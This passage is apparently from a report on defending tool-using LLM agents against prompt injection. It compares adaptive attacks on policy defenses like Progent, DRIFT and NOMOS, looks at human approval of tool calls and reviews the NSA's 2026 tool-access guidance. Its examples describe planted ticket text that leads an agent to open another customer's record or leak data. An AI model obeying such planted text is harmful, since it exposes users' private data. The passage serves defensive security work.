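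Checking calls against fixed rules adds little delay. NOMOS took about three microseconds per decision. When a language model judged each change instead, the average simulated conversation took 37.1 seconds rather than 21.3, and the share of completed tasks was about the same.

### Attackers who adapt

Most of the attack results above come from fixed test messages. A real attacker can reword a message and try again, which may defeat a defense that did well on the benchmark. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defenses against an attacker that revised its messages based on which ones had worked. On GPT-4o-mini, one filter designed to detect planted instructions blocked every fixed attack, but 28.0% of the revised attacks succeeded.

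Policy systems resisted attacks better. Against the same model, the adaptive attacker succeeded 52.4% of the time with no defense and 7.7% of the time against Progent. The attack success rate against DRIFT, a similar system that also uses a model to judge suspicious text, rose from 2.6% to 6.4%. CaMeL was the most effective defense overall, but it reduced the task completion rate the most on four of the five models tested. Progent reduced it by at most 7 percentage points.

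Attack success also depended heavily on how the user worded the request. With no defense, fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 87.5% of cases where the user let outside text determine the action, such as a request to do everything on a to-do list, and in 43.3% of cases where the user fully specified the request. A support worker who says "do whatever this ticket asks" is making the riskier kind of request. With Progent and DRIFT, attack success stayed at or below 11% for both kinds.

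Other adaptive tests are less demanding. Shi and colleagues tried three adaptive attacks on Progent and found only small increases in attack success. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), an independent test with three runs, reports that the standard attack succeeded against Progent 4.2% of the time and the adaptive one 2.6%. None of the 144 adaptive attacks on NOMOS reached the attacker's goal, though in 7 of them the agent again paid someone already in the transaction history. Without a defense, those attacks succeeded only 34.7% of the time, compared with 46.5% for the standard ones. An adaptive attack that does worse than a standard one is weak evidence of what a skilled attacker could achieve.

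*Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reports that 4 of 42 adaptive attacks succeeded against a system that checks each argument against the user's intent. The researchers strengthened the system with those kinds of attack in mind, so new kinds might succeed more often.

Newer models also leave less for a policy to prevent. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), two 2026 models resisted all 20 standard banking attacks without any defense. Adding a gateway that allowed payments only to known recipients reduced ordinary task completion from 100% to 80%, because it blocked one legitimate payment to someone new. The gateway did refuse seven calls that the models directed to the attacker, but its benefit in this test was small. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) found that newer agents that resist planted instructions can still act on falsified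 data, and that most policy systems stop only some of these attacks.

### Asking a person

Human approval is a call-time check in which a person makes the decision, so its quality depends on what that person sees. Several approval dialogs described earlier hid the end of a long argument, where the stolen data was. A policy can make the request much clearer by showing why the call needs approval. In the ticket example, the reason is that the two customer numbers don't match.

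A policy can also reduce the number of approval requests. If the support desk handles 200 tickets a day and "Ask before edits" applies to replies, workers have to approve at least 200 replies a day. The policy above requires approval only when the agent tries to open another customer's record, or tries to reply after reading one. Workers might see a few such requests a day, each with a specific reason to look closely.

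Shi and colleagues provide some figures on approval. Only 6% of the changes to Progent's rules would have permitted new calls and therefore needed approval. At that rate, even if every one of the support desk's 800 daily calls led to a change, workers would see 48 requests. The researchers also compared ways of answering them:

| How Progent handled the rules | Attack success |
|---|---|
| No changes after the first set of rules | 2.5% |
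| Every change approved automatically | 1.0% |
| A careful person reviewed the first rules and every expansion | 0% |

Approving everything did little harm here, probably because the model that wrote the rules rarely proposed what the attacker wanted. The result for careful review depends partly on the researchers' assumption that the reviewer would reject a malicious address, which a tired worker may not do.

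The concern that employees approve requests without reading them is reasonable, and vendors share it. But neither this experiment nor the NSA's criticism of weak approval processes measures how often real employees do this, and the extent of the problem in companies that use agents is unknown.

A company could measure how often its workers approve calls they should refuse. It could occasionally insert a harmless test request that a careful reader would refuse, such as opening an invented customer's record for an unrelated ticket, and count how many workers approve it. If 15 out of 50 did, the company would know not to rely on approval for anything it can't undo. Fixed rules should block calls that are never legitimate, such as exporting the customer list to answer a ticket, so that workers decide only the doubtful cases.

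### What the NSA recommends

The NSA's May 2026 guidance contains several recommendations on tool access. It gives no measurements of how much any of them reduces attacks, but other studies have tested parts of the advice:

| Recommendation | What it would mean for the example company | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Trust zones | Keep tools for public help pages apart from tools for customer records | General security practice |
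| Parameter validation | Check each argument's format, size and fit with the task | Measured in part, in tests of Progent and NOMOS |
| Outgoing filters | Let tool servers contact only named outside addresses | General security practice |
| Scanning of tool outputs | Look for planted instructions before passing results on | Measured, with weak results against adaptive attackers |
| Logs of every call | Record the tool, arguments and identities, and where feasible a hash of the result | General security practice |
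| Network scans | Look regularly for unapproved, outdated or unprotected tool servers | General security practice |

Parameter validation covers two different checks. Checking a customer number's format stops malformed requests, but it can't distinguish C-7710 from C-2093 because both are well formed. The experiments support the stricter check, which compares the argument with the task or with a company rule.

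The NSA suggests grouping tools by the sensitivity of their data and running a local tool server for private data where possible. It also warns against letting a privileged system accept unchecked data from a less trusted one. For the support agent, the ticketing server has to count as less trusted even though the company runs it, because strangers write the tickets.

A filter on outgoing traffic would stop a compromised tool server from sending records to an unknown website, but it wouldn't stop the agent from posting those records in a ticket reply, because the ticketing server is an approved destination.

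Logging can shorten an attack and show whose data the company lost, but it doesn't prevent the first theft. The NSA recommends sending the logs to the company's existing security monitoring system, which can flag repeated authorization failures or unexpected tools. The company should protect these logs as carefully as the customer database, because the logged arguments may contain personal data. Microsoft leaves sensitive content out of its logs by default and masks what investigators need to keep.

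Network scans complement the inventory. The NSA advises repeating them and comparing the results, because tool servers may change the network ports they use. It also recommends recording each approved server's version, patches and known problems. Then, when a flaw such as Langflow's becomes public, the company can look up which of its servers are affected instead of asking every team.
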